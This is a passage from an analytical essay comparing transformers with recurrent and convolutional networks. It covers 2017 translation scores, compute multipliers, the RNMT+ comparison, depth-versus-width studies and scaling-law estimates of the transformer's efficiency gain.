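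In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, Gehring and colleagues replaced the recurrent network in the decoder, the half that writes the translation, as well (*Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*). Their system, ConvS2S, trained on all positions in parallel and used attention in every decoder layer. It scored 25.16 BLEU on English-German and 40.46 on English-French, slightly ahead of the 24.6 and 39.92 of GNMT, a leading recurrent system that Google had built for its translation service. The transformer's addition was to combine parallel training with a direct connection between any two words.

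James Bradbury, Stephen Merity and two co-workers at Salesforce tried to keep recurrence but make it faster in *Quasi-Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). In their network, a convolution computes the gates for all positions at once from the neighbouring tokens. Only the LSTM-style update still runs in order, and it multiplies and adds entry by entry, without large matrices. They reported speeds up to 16 times those of an LSTM, with better predictions at the same width.

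Later users saw smaller gains. *SHAQ* (2021), a project on compact language models, reports that a quasi-recurrent network trained in less than half the time of the LSTM it replaced and had a lower error, 1.126 bits per character against 1.208. In *Disentangling Human Dynamics for Pedestrian Locomotion Forecasting with Noisy Supervision* (2019), which predicts how people in video will move, the switch cut the time per batch by 7 percent, from 886 to 825 milliseconds. "Up to 16 times" was a best case, and the speedup depends on sequence length and batch size. Even so, these results show that most of the wait comes from the matrix multiplication inside the loop, which an engineer can move outside without giving up recurrence. Newer recurrent models that train in parallel have taken this much further.

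### Did the transformer win because it suited the chips?

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) named the suspicion that a design like the transformer's might owe its success to GPUs. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Hooker used the early history of computing to argue that such lotteries can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures. On this view, LSTMs may have been a good idea poorly suited to the chips of the time, which offered massive parallelism rather than the fast sequential steps LSTMs needed.

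This is partly right. The near-doubling of arithmetic per GPU had nothing to do with how well either network understood sentences, and a chip that ran sequential steps efficiently would have shrunk it. But fitting the hardware well can't have been enough, because ConvS2S also fit it well. In tests by Chen and colleagues, ConvS2S ran about 1.26 trillion operations per second on each GPU, about 50% more than the LSTM translator, but scored 3.5 BLEU points lower on English-German.

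"Lottery" also suggests an accident, but the transformer's fit with its hardware was partly deliberate. Vaswani and colleagues preferred dot products to the small scoring network of earlier attention systems because dot products run on highly optimized matrix multiplication code. Reducing sequential work was one of their stated aims. A design with few sequential steps would also have had an advantage on almost any hardware that could have trained large networks in 2017, not just one maker's chips, because it has long been easier to put more arithmetic units on a chip than to make each one faster.

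The lottery argument applies more strongly to what came after these first results. Hooker warned that more specialized chips make it increasingly expensive to pursue ideas that don't suit them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this to the transformer. If chip designers optimize for it, a rival such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several rounds, may never get efficient hardware even if it would be better in the long run. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that algorithms can also shape hardware, since researchers can write them for chips that don't exist yet and so create a market for those chips. That is true for a laboratory with money and patience, but it is less help to a small group whose idea runs slowly today. The present dominance of transformers is therefore weaker evidence of their merit than their first results were.

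### The translation scores of 2017

The first results came from two standard collections of sentence pairs, 4.5 million for English-German and 36 million for English-French. Vaswani and colleagues trained a base model for 12 hours and a big one for three and a half days, both on a single machine with eight GPUs. On English-German, the base model scored 27.3 and the big one 28.4, compared with 26.03 for the best earlier single system. On English-French, the big model scored 41.8, compared with 40.56 for the best earlier single system. The paper's running text gives the big model's score as 41.0, but the abstract and table give 41.8. The base model scored 38.1 on English-French, lower than every earlier system with a French score in the table.

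"Attention Is All You Need" lists the training compute of each system in FLOP, so a reader can divide an older system's compute by the transformer's. Some of the older entries are ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. The best older single system was a recurrent translator with a mixture of experts.

| Older system | German, against base | German, against big | French, against big |
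|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 7.0 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| ConvS2S | 2.9 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| Mixture of experts | 6.1 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| GNMT ensemble | 55 | 7.8 | 48 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 23 | 3.3 | 52 |

The transformer scored higher in every pairing. Each number is therefore a lower bound, because a compute multiplier compares the compute needed to reach equal quality, and the older systems would have needed still more to catch up. The 0.4 means that ConvS2S reached its lower score with less than half the big transformer's compute, which is very weak evidence of how much it would have needed to match the transformer's score.

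This table came up in a short exchange between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano in 2021. Christiano expected progress in AI to come mostly from many small improvements, and he said he would be surprised by a clever innovation that did more good than spending four times as much on compute. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer would have counted in the year it came out. Christiano first guessed that it probably wouldn't. Then he looked at the paper and put the gain at about 100 times for English-German and "more like 10x" for English-French, which he admitted was surprising on his view. Yudkowsky advised having someone check the number, even though it helped his own case.

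One reader of the exchange estimated the speedup and got anything from none to more than 300 times. Dividing each system's BLEU score by its compute made the base transformer about 6 to 40 times better than the older systems and the big one about 1 to 6 times better. This is a poor measure because quality does not rise in proportion to compute. It also gives the implausible result that the base transformer is about six times better than the big one.

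The reader's other method, which compares returns on additional compute, is easy to reproduce. Going from the base to the big transformer takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP and adds 1.1 points in German. Going from one GNMT network to the ensemble takes about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP and adds 1.7 points. Per FLOP, the transformer's improvement is about five times as large. The same calculation for French gives a ratio well over 100, because the big transformer beat the base one by 3.7 points there. But much of that gain must reflect how badly the base model did on French. It had eight times as many sentence pairs to learn from as in German and was probably too small for them. The method also gives the transformer a much larger advantage in French than in German, the opposite of Christiano's reading.

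Christiano didn't show how he got 100. The largest German compute ratio is only 55, but 100 can be reached by extrapolating. If each further eightfold increase in compute had kept adding 1.7 points, the GNMT ensemble would have needed about 13 times its actual compute to reach 28.4, or about 100 times what the big transformer used. The same assumption gives about 140 for French, so it doesn't explain his figure of 10.

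The size of the transformer's advantage depends mostly on whether an ensemble is a fair baseline. The ensembles used about eight times as much compute as single networks and gained only 0.8 to 1.7 points. If the same compute would have produced a larger and better recurrent network, comparing the transformer with an ensemble exaggerates its advantage. The comparison is fair if recurrent networks had stopped improving with size, because an ensemble was then the best use of the extra compute. The reader who did the recheck noticed this problem but did not resolve it.

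Vaswani and colleagues estimated the FLOP figures in the 2017 table by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and by an estimate of the speed each type of GPU could sustain, rather than by counting operations. For the base transformer this is 12 hours × 8 GPUs × 9.5 trillion operations per second, or 3.3 × 10^18. If a system left its GPUs half idle, its figure therefore includes operations that the GPUs could have performed but didn't. So the ratios in the table measure GPU time, adjusted for the type of chip, and they already include whatever the transformer gained by keeping the hardware busy.

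### A recurrent translator with the same training

The 2017 comparison also didn't separate the effect of the transformer's architecture from that of its training techniques, a weakness that a group at Google addressed the following year. New architectures usually come with new training techniques, and a rival trained without them will look worse than it is. The transformer used several, including label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less certain of the right answer. When Vaswani and colleagues removed label smoothing from the base model, its score fell by 0.5 BLEU points, compared with its total lead of 1.3 points over the best earlier single system.

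Chen and colleagues gave a recurrent translator, GNMT, as many of these advantages as they could and called the result RNMT+. It processed the source sentence with six LSTM layers, each running in both directions, and produced the translation with eight more. They replaced GNMT's single attention head with four, added label smoothing, and applied layer normalization inside each LSTM cell, rescaling its numbers as the transformer does between its layers. They also synchronized the GPUs' updates to the network and gradually increased the size of the updates at the start of training. The team included two of the transformer's inventors, Llion Jones and Niki Parmar, so it was unlikely to be hostile to the transformer.

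| System | German BLEU | French BLEU | Hours of training (German, French) | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (earlier published result) | 24.67 | 38.95 | – | – |
| Transformer, big | 27.94 | 40.73 | 48, 120 | 16 |
| RNMT+ | 28.49 | 41.00 | 40, 120 | 32 |

RNMT+ scored slightly higher than the transformer on both language pairs. The transformer's scores are a little lower than in 2017 because Chen and colleagues scored all their own models without averaging several saved versions of the network or post-processing the output.

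The compute figures are more revealing than the scores. Both systems went through the French data a little over eight times before they stopped improving. RNMT+ needed about 8 percent fewer operations than the transformer in French and about 18 percent fewer in German, but it used twice as much GPU time in French and 1.7 times as much in German. It finished as early as it did only because it had twice as many GPUs. Removing recurrence from a well-trained translator thus saved no arithmetic but roughly halved the GPU time. That saving, a factor of about two, is far below 10 or 100. It is also below Christiano's threshold of four, as he had first guessed, though his test was about the competition in 2017, before RNMT+ existed.

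A single recurrent network scored 28.49 BLEU in German, about two points above the 2017 ensembles. Differences in scoring might explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. This partly answers the question left open by the recheck, too. Recurrent translators could still improve without ensembling, so the ratios of 20 to 55 mostly reflect an inefficient baseline.

The transformer paper contributed more than speed. RNMT+ kept attention and took its multiple heads from the transformer. When Chen and colleagues removed techniques one at a time on English-French, RNMT+ lost 0.6 points without multiple heads, 0.7 without label smoothing and 1.3 without synchronized updates. Without layer normalization, training became unstable and broke down. Of these techniques, only multiple heads were new with the transformer. Researchers had published the others by 2016, and any group working on LSTMs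 could have combined them, but only the transformer's success prompted someone to do it. RNMT+ improved on GNMT by 3.8 points in German and 2.1 in French, more than the big transformer did. Most of the gap in quality that readers saw in 2017 therefore came from techniques a recurrent network could also use.

They also paired the half of each system that reads the source sentence with the half of the other that writes the translation. A transformer reading and an LSTM writing scored 41.12 in French, about the same as RNMT+ by itself, while the reverse pairing scored only 39.92. So in translation, self-attention was better for reading and recurrence was better for writing. This counts against the view that the transformer was plainly superior from the start, because the language models that later made it famous write text one token at a time, and their design descends from the writing half,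 where the LSTM had done better.

The comparison covers one large model of each type, trained on single sentences, and its designers had tuned RNMT+ themselves but used the transformer largely as they found it. At this model size and text length, the recurrent model needed about twice as much GPU time and was no worse in quality. In 2018, neither result could show what would happen with a thousand times more compute, or with texts too long for an LSTM to retain.

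## How much depth, width and other design details matter

Attention holds only about a third of the parameters in a standard transformer layer, though it gets most of the credit for the architecture. The feed-forward unit holds the rest, and residual connections and normalization keep a tall stack of layers trainable. Vaswani and colleagues took all of these parts from earlier work. Since 2017 researchers have varied the parts, their sizes and the number of layers, and most of the changes have made surprisingly little difference. Both sides of the dispute about insight can cite that finding, but it is limited evidence for either position.

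### The borrowed parts of the layer

The feed-forward unit is a small neural network of a kind that dates from the 1980s. In the standard 2017 model it expands each position's 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and shrinks the result back to 512:

`FFN(x) = max(0, x W₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂`

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets. Each layer has its own matrices and uses the same ones at every position. Without the zeroing step, the two multiplications would be equivalent to a single one, and the unit could do much less.

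A residual connection adds a part's input to its output. If F is the attention step or the feed-forward unit, the network passes on x + F(x) instead of F(x), so F only has to learn a correction to x. During training, the error signal can travel back down the stack through the additions, much as it travels back through time in an LSTM. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) credits residual connections to Kaiming He and colleagues, who used them to train image-recognition networks with more than a hundred layers. GNMT, Google's recurrent translator, already had them between its LSTM layers. Only vectors of equal length can be added, so Vaswani and colleagues gave every part of the standard model 512 outputs.

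Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton introduced layer normalization in 2016. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation, so (2, 4, 6, 8) becomes (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). Learned parameters then scale and shift each entry. The 2017 model normalized the running sum after each part's output was added to it. Later models normalize the input to each part instead, which leaves the running sum unchanged. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, report that every transformer implementation of the day had made this change because it improved training, so the original design wasn't the best one even in how its basic parts were connected.

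### Different shapes, the same size

The best-known test of model shape comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the OpenAI paper whose recipe for allocating compute Chinchilla later corrected. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on web text. They kept the parameter count fixed while varying the number of heads, the size of the feed-forward unit, or the number of layers, adjusting the width to compensate.

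In a standard layer, attention has four matrices with width × width entries, and the feed-forward unit has two that are each four times as large. The total for a model is therefore

`parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²`

so a model with a quarter of the layers and twice the width has the same number of parameters. The experiments included these three shapes:

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Numbers stored per token of text |
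|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4,288 | 1.32 billion | 51,456 |
| 48 | 1,600 | 1.47 billion | 153,600 |
| 207 | 768 | 1.47 billion | 317,952 |

Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss generally changed by only a few percent, even when the ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40. The loss of a six-layer model was within 3 percent of that of a 48-layer model with the same shape as the largest GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The six-layer model had about 10 percent fewer parameters, a difference they corrected for.

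Making up a 3 percent deficit in loss takes about 1.8 times as much training compute, because in the same paper the loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05 (1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.8). That is a lot of money in a large training run, but 3 percent is still a small penalty for changing the number of layers by a factor of eight. By comparison, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by 5 percent.

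Models with fewer than two layers and those with the most extreme shapes were exceptions. The result also depends on which parameters are counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table of vectors that stand for tokens. In a model with two layers and a width of 128, this table holds 6.4 million parameters and the layers only 0.4 million, so the table makes up most of a full count. When they included the table, depth seemed to matter a great deal.

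Two layers are enough for a regular scaling law, at least on short passages. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the losses of two-layer transformers, with widths from 64 to 2,048 and passages of 100 tokens, followed a smooth curve. But a smooth curve doesn't show that two layers are the best depth, and these models might have had lower losses with the same number of parameters spread over more layers.

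Kaplan and colleagues suggested that depth would matter little if deep transformers behaved like ensembles of shallower ones, and Liu and Gore later made this idea part of their theory. Residual connections make it plausible because each layer adds a correction to a running sum. If the corrections are small and of a similar kind, it won't matter much whether they come from many thin layers or a few wide ones.

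Shape has a larger effect on the time and memory needed to run a model. Each extra layer adds a step for every token the model generates and another set of keys and values to store. The last column of the table shows how many numbers are stored in the plain design, in which every head keeps its own keys and values. The 207-layer model stores six times as many as the six-layer one and takes about 35 times as many steps per token. Since the loss varies so little, a developer has good reason to choose the shape based on time and memory.

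### Too shallow and too deep

Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* that Kaplan and colleagues concluded too much from their data. In that data, models with up to six layers clearly gained from extra depth. Extra depth made little difference among the deeper models, which the chart grouped together on one curve.

Levine and colleagues explain this with a measure called separation rank. For a text split into two halves, it is the smallest number of terms in a sum that reproduces the network's output, where each term multiplies something computed from one half by something computed from the other. A rank of 1 means that the network can't model any relation between the halves, and a higher rank means that it can model more complicated ones. Attention multiplies a query, a key and a value, all computed from the layer below, so the number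 of inputs multiplied together roughly triples with each layer. The rank then grows extremely fast with depth. But a narrow vector can hold only a limited number of combinations, so beyond about log₃(width) layers, another layer adds no more than extra width would.

The proof covers a simplified network without softmax, normalization or the zeroing step, so they also trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 48 layers and up to 600 million parameters. For each depth they looked for the width at which the next deeper model started to win, and found

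`ln(width) ≈ 5.04 + 0.0555 × layers`

The points lie very close to this line, so the theory predicted the form of the relation. But the theorem taken literally gives a slope twenty times steeper. For a width of 1,600, it puts the threshold at about seven layers, while the fit puts it at 42. The theory also did not predict that a model could be too deep and do worse than a shallower one of the same size, as happened with several of the smaller models.

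For 1.47 billion parameters, the fit gives an optimal shape of roughly 43 layers with a width of 1,700, which is close to GPT-2's. The six-layer model is much too shallow by this standard, yet it did only 3 percent worse. Levine and colleagues also projected that GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, should have had 80 layers instead of 96, and that its 13-billion-parameter version should have had 60 instead of 40. The larger model is about 300 times the size of the largest they tested, so that projection is a long extrapolation.

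Not everyone follows the advice to build small models deeper. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave their standard 1.2-billion-parameter model 24 layers and a width of 2,048, the same as OpenAI's GPT-3 version of similar size. According to the fit, the recommended depth for the GPT-3 version is about 42 layers.

### When the loss is a poor guide

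Kaplan and colleagues measured only how well models predict text. In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) trained more than 200 transformers with 5 million to 30 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on particular tasks such as answering questions about a passage. They confirmed that the loss before fine-tuning depends mostly on size. Scores after fine-tuning also depended strongly on shape, and deeper models tended to score higher.

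In one comparison by Tay and colleagues, a 24-layer model with 2.9 billion parameters had a loss of 1.487, and a 36-layer model with 1.1 billion had 1.564, about 5 percent worse. After fine-tuning, the smaller model scored 79.3 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and the larger one 78.0. Most of the larger model's parameters were in very wide feed-forward units. Extra depth stopped being worthwhile at around 32 to 36 layers, and Tay and colleagues warned that it doesn't suit very large machines, since layers have to run one after another, while thousands of chips can share the work of a wide layer.

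A gap of about one point is small for this kind of test. When Narang and colleagues fine-tuned five models with the same number of parameters but different depths, the 12-layer model scored lowest on SuperGLUE, below both shallower and deeper models. That pattern is probably due to chance, since depth can't explain it. Tay and colleagues' case for deep, narrow models is stronger than any one of their comparisons, because these models did well at several sizes and, in a separate test, did at least as well as the standard model on 11 of 12 further tasks.

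Small differences in loss can also hide large failures. Zhao and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that scores each token independently. The loss rose by only 2.4 percent, but the average score on twelve benchmarks fell by 16 percentage points. They saw such mismatches only when they changed how attention produces its output, not when they changed the residual connections, so this doesn't directly undermine the results on depth and width. But a loss "within 3 percent" doesn't guarantee that two models can do the same things.

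### Forty changes, few improvements

By 2021 researchers had proposed dozens of modifications to the transformer, usually reporting gains. Narang and colleagues rebuilt more than forty variants in one code base and compared them with a standard model of 223 million parameters, using the same training settings wherever they could. Most variants didn't help, and many of those that did were minor changes. One was SwiGLU, a feed-forward unit that multiplies two versions of its expanded vector, which lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.789. Other successful variants made the model bigger or slower, or had originated in the same code base. The success of this last group suggests that some published gains depend on details of the software.

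New designs may do worse than the standard transformer because they need different settings. Narang and colleagues tested 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two beat the variant's first result, and the best still fell short of the standard model. They also asked the inventors of twelve techniques to check the code, and all six who replied approved it. But tuning one variant is weak evidence about the others, and engineers had spent years finding settings that suited the standard transformer.

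Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on 19 newer changes at 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the baseline three times from different random starting points to measure how much the scores vary by chance. After correcting for the number of changes tested, they found two improvements, but training with one of them broke down at 3 billion parameters. The other, Softpick, sets attention weights below the average to zero. It raised the average benchmark score from 48.3 to 49.2 percent.

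Refinement may still help. The 2026 baseline already contained SwiGLU and a simpler form of normalization, both of which had helped in the 2021 test, so new changes had to improve on a stronger design. At 3 billion parameters, all seven of the promising changes that trained successfully beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points, although Zhao and colleagues trained that baseline only once, so it may have been an unlucky run. Most single changes in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues also produced a gain, but of less than a factor of two.

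### From details to the whole design

The shape experiments compare transformers with other transformers. Every model in them has self-attention, residual connections and parallel training, so the experiments can't measure how much these features matter, and they don't show that architecture as a whole hardly matters. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) makes a related criticism of earlier scaling studies, each of which had used a single transformer implementation throughout.

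The results of Narang and colleagues allow a better test, because some of their variants removed a whole part:

| Variant | Loss | SuperGLUE | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 12 layers | 1.838 | 71.66 | 26.62 |
| 6, 8, 18 or 24 layers, same parameters | 1.831–1.857 | 73.55–76.45 | 26.66–27.10 |
| Two schemes that do without normalization | 1.939, 2.067 | 61.69, 58.56 | 26.37, 26.31 |
| Convolution in place of self-attention, two versions | 1.989, 2.047 | 63.07, 58.30 | 24.73, 17.03 |
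| Self-attention without matching, three versions | 1.962–2.009 | 54.27–62.78 | 26.42–26.63 |

The models in the last row still average over the other positions, but they don't compare queries with keys to set the weights. In one version the weights are the same for every text. Changing the depth by a factor of four moved the loss by 0.026. Removing the query-key comparison, or all of self-attention, raised it by 0.12 to 0.21, five to eight times as much. Omitting normalization, which the transformer's inventors had borrowed, raised the loss about as much as removing the attention named in their paper's title.

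Surprisingly, models that never compared the words in a sentence with one another translated as well as the standard transformer, though they scored far lower on SuperGLUE. Translation, the task that first made the transformer known, was therefore a poor test of how much those comparisons help.

Even these variants keep the rest of the transformer, and none of them is an LSTM. Levine and colleagues cite a comparison that includes an LSTM-based model. Ofir Press and colleagues rearranged a transformer to do all of its attention before all of its feed-forward processing. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, its loss rose by about 0.01, a difference that could be due to chance. The best earlier result from an LSTM-based model was worse by 0.45. But nobody had matched the two kinds of model for size or training compute, so the 0.45 gap doesn't measure the effect of architecture alone.

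Someone on Hanson's side could cite these results to argue that structure matters much less than scale, since scale can make up for careless design. Doubling a model's size helped more than an eightfold change in depth hurt. By Levine and colleagues' formula, OpenAI chose the wrong shape for GPT-3, yet the model was still among the strongest language models of its day. The weakness of this argument is that OpenAI was careless only about quantities that the 2017 design had left open.

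Yudkowsky's side can answer that a few people found a simple arrangement, and that years of tuning by a whole field then added little to it. That might happen after a real insight, but it might also happen if any reasonable design would have achieved most of the same performance, with data and compute setting the limit. The table is some evidence against the second explanation, because convolution in the same stack did clearly worse. However, the convolutional version might have closed some of the gap if it had received as many years of tuning as the standard model.

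Insensitivity to shape may be one of the transformer's merits, since some kinds of network lack it. *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) notes that in image recognition, performance depends strongly on choices such as depth and width. OpenAI could go from GPT-2 to a model more than a hundred times larger without finding the ideal shape first. Vaswani and colleagues didn't claim this advantage in 2017, and they couldn't have learned of it from models with six layers in each half.

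## How LSTMs and transformers scale with compute

To find out whether the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute, researchers train models of each kind in a range of sizes and compare how fast the losses fall. Results from groups at OpenAI, Amazon and MIT favour the transformer for large models and long texts. Estimates of its lead range from a factor of about 7 to more than 300, and much of the difference comes from how far researchers extend a fitted curve past the largest model they trained.

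### Level at the start of a passage

When Kaplan and colleagues worked out OpenAI's scaling laws, they also trained LSTMs on the same web text as the transformers, in passages of 1,024 tokens. They compared networks with the same number of parameters, excluding the embedding table. The LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as the transformers did, but predicted later ones less well. The transformers' predictions kept improving along the passage, following a power law in the token's position, and improved faster in larger models.

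The average gap therefore depends on passage length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two networks tie on the first 100 tokens and that the LSTM's loss is 0.3 higher on every later token. The average gap is then 0.27 over passages of 1,024 tokens but only 0.07 over passages of 128. A researcher who tested only short passages would call the two networks nearly equal.

Matching models by parameter count is a rough substitute for matching them by compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that the Universal Transformer did slightly better than a standard transformer with the same number of parameters, but it needed more arithmetic because it applied its one repeated layer several times per token. An LSTM uses each parameter about once per token, as a standard transformer does, so comparing those two by parameter count is fairer. The comparison still doesn't show which design makes better use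 of limited compute, because Kaplan and colleagues trained the models in their size comparisons until they had nearly stopped improving.

### Speech, and a formula for a growing multiplier

A year later, *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021), from Amazon's Alexa group, compared LSTMs and transformers by compute. Droppo and Elibol trained both on up to 23,000 hours of voice commands and questions spoken at home. Each network read 100 short slices of sound per second of audio and predicted the next ten, and the loss was the average error in the predicted sound. Both used residual connections and layer normalization. In preliminary tests, LSTMs did best with 256 units of width for each layer in the network, and transformers with 64, so a four-layer LSTM was 1,024 units wide and a four-layer transformer was 256.

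The LSTM and the transformer approached the same minimum loss, 0.306. The reducible loss, the part above that minimum, fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer. Halving it took 64 times as much compute for the LSTM and 34 times as much for the transformer. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol projected that the transformer would overtake it as the models grew.

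Two exponents are enough to work out how fast the compute multiplier changes. Write the LSTM's reducible loss as A × C^(−a) and the transformer's as B × T^(−b), where C and T are the compute that each uses, and assume that both have the same floor. The transformer matches the LSTM when

`B × T^(−b) = A × C^(−a)`

Solving for T gives

`T = (B/A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b)`

and dividing C by T gives

`multiplier = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)`

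If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is constant. If the transformer's exponent is larger, the multiplier grows without limit as C increases. In that case, it starts below 1 if A is small enough compared with B. The formula does not cover a plateau, where the floors differ.

For speech the power is 1 − 0.167/0.197, or about 0.152, so the multiplier grows slowly, by a factor of 1.4 with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. Starting from the budget at which the two designs are equally efficient, compute would have to grow by a factor of almost four million before the transformer was ten times as efficient. Droppo and Elibol did not publish A and B, so the formula shows how fast the multiplier grows in speech but not how large it is.

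The compute multiplier depends on whether the budget is the LSTM's or the transformer's. The formula gives how many times less compute a transformer needs to match an LSTM with budget C. How many times more compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer with budget T is a different multiplier, which grows as T^(b/a − 1). For speech, this second multiplier grows by a factor of 1.5 for each tenfold increase in budget, compared with 1.4 for the first. With the exponents for written text, the two multipliers differ much more.

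### Small models on web text

Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters with LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on written text. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that every model would reach its most efficient point before training ended. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, separately for each design, trying eight values at each of eleven widths in short runs. The LSTM had a single layer and mostly followed a recipe that Gábor Melis and colleagues published in 2017. A two-layer LSTM did worse at every size.

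To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. At a loss of 4.4 the factor was 29. The fitted curves have A = 39.7 and a = 0.067 for the LSTM, and B = 86.2 and b = 0.093 for the modern transformer. Putting them into the formula gives a multiplier of roughly

`0.00024 × C^0.28`

which is about 7 at 10^16 FLOP and grows 1.9 times with each tenfold increase. On these curves the transformer would go from parity to a tenfold advantage when compute grew about 3,800 times, compared with the millions needed in speech.

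At a budget of 10^20 FLOP, an LSTM does as well as a transformer with one ninetieth of that compute, and a transformer does as well as an LSTM with about 540 times more. Both figures are correct and come from the same two curves, so anyone comparing multipliers from different papers has to know which model's budget each number refers to.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the budgets of real models, using the trend among notable systems. Their figure of 2 × 10^23 FLOP for 2025, with budgets growing about fourfold a year, implies about 2 × 10^18 in 2017 and 10^22 in 2023. For the switch from LSTMs to transformers, they get a multiplier of about 77 at 2017 budgets and 352 at 2023 budgets. These multipliers fit the published curves if the budget is the transformer's. They use the "retro" transformer, trained with OpenAI's original recipe for dividing compute between parameters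 and text, so that they can count the gains from the Chinchilla correction and later refinements separately.

All the improvements together amount to a factor of 3,360 by 2023, and the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 percent of that on a logarithmic scale. Logarithms are the natural way to divide credit among factors that multiply, since two tenfold improvements make a hundredfold improvement and each contributes half. The Chinchilla correction, mixture of experts and smaller refinements account for the remaining 28 percent, a factor of about 9.5.

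People still quote figures from an earlier version of the paper, which put the small-scale multipliers at 6.3 and 26 and the total by 2023 at 6,930. Between versions, the measured gaps rose by 10 to 25 percent while the extrapolated total fell by half, which suggests that results from small models only loosely constrain estimates for large ones.

Even the small-scale gap depends on how it is measured. The fitted curves make the modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, but when Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs, the figure was 5.9. The modern transformer's advantage over the retro transformer, the design closest to what the 2017 paper introduced, changed much more, from 1.33 times on the fitted curves to 2.7 times in the individual runs. Dividing the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM by its gain over the retro transformer gives the retro design's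 own gain over the LSTM, which is about 5.9 times by the curves and only 2.2 times by the runs. The case for a large gain from the original design therefore rests mostly on the slope of its curve. The fits support that case better, since the retro transformer's curve is nearly as steep as the modern one's.

### Estimates from published models

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted one statistical model to results from about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, of which 103 were transformers and most of the others recurrent. The fit included a steady improvement with each year, to separate the effect of being a transformer from that of being recent. Being a transformer lowered the reducible loss by an estimated 4.6 percent, equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

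The compute estimate depends heavily on how a difference in loss is converted to compute. A 4.6 percent difference in loss equals a 7.2-fold difference in compute only if loss falls with compute to a power of about 0.024. With the power of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues measured, the same difference in loss would equal a 2.6-fold difference in compute. Ho and colleagues generally left the loss floor out of their fits because they could not estimate it from their data, and leaving it out makes a curve look flatter.

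Ho and colleagues also assumed that a transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every size. Their multiplier hardly changes with scale, rising from 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2 at 10^25, but that follows almost entirely from the assumption and is no evidence against a steeper slope for transformers. They also tried versions in which the exponents changed over time, and these predicted held-out results nearly as well as their preferred version. Data from two hundred published models is therefore not enough to distinguish a constant gain from a growing one.

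Ho and colleagues credit the transformer with about 20 percent of the progress in algorithms over nine years, or nearly two years' worth, while Gundlach and colleagues credit it with 72 percent. Most of the difference comes from letting the transformer's multiplier grow with compute. Ho and colleagues also divide by a larger total, 22,000 instead of 3,360, but this explains less of the difference, since on a logarithmic scale a factor of 352 would still be 59 percent of the larger total.

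Ho and colleagues assumed that everyone's methods in a given year were equally good, although some laboratories are well ahead of others. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the estimated yearly rate of progress several times slower. Ho and colleagues also did not control for passage length, and they warned that longer passages might favor the transformer.

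*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives a third estimate, 20 to 50, based on the compute figures in the 2017 translation results. Both ends of the range use the ensemble version of ConvS2S, which has no recurrence, so the estimate does not apply to LSTMs. Ho and colleagues quote a figure of 61 from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI, but it is also for translation and compares the transformer with a 2014 system. Ho and colleagues' own estimate for the switch from LSTMs is 7.2, though Gundlach and colleagues cite it as about 60.

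| Source | What it compares | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Plain LSTM and modern transformer | 7.9 at a loss of 5.3, 29 at 4.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | Plain LSTM and early-style transformer | 77 at 2017 budgets, 352 at 2023 budgets |
| Ho and colleagues | Published models of many kinds | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Convolutional ensemble and 2017 transformer | 20 to 50 |

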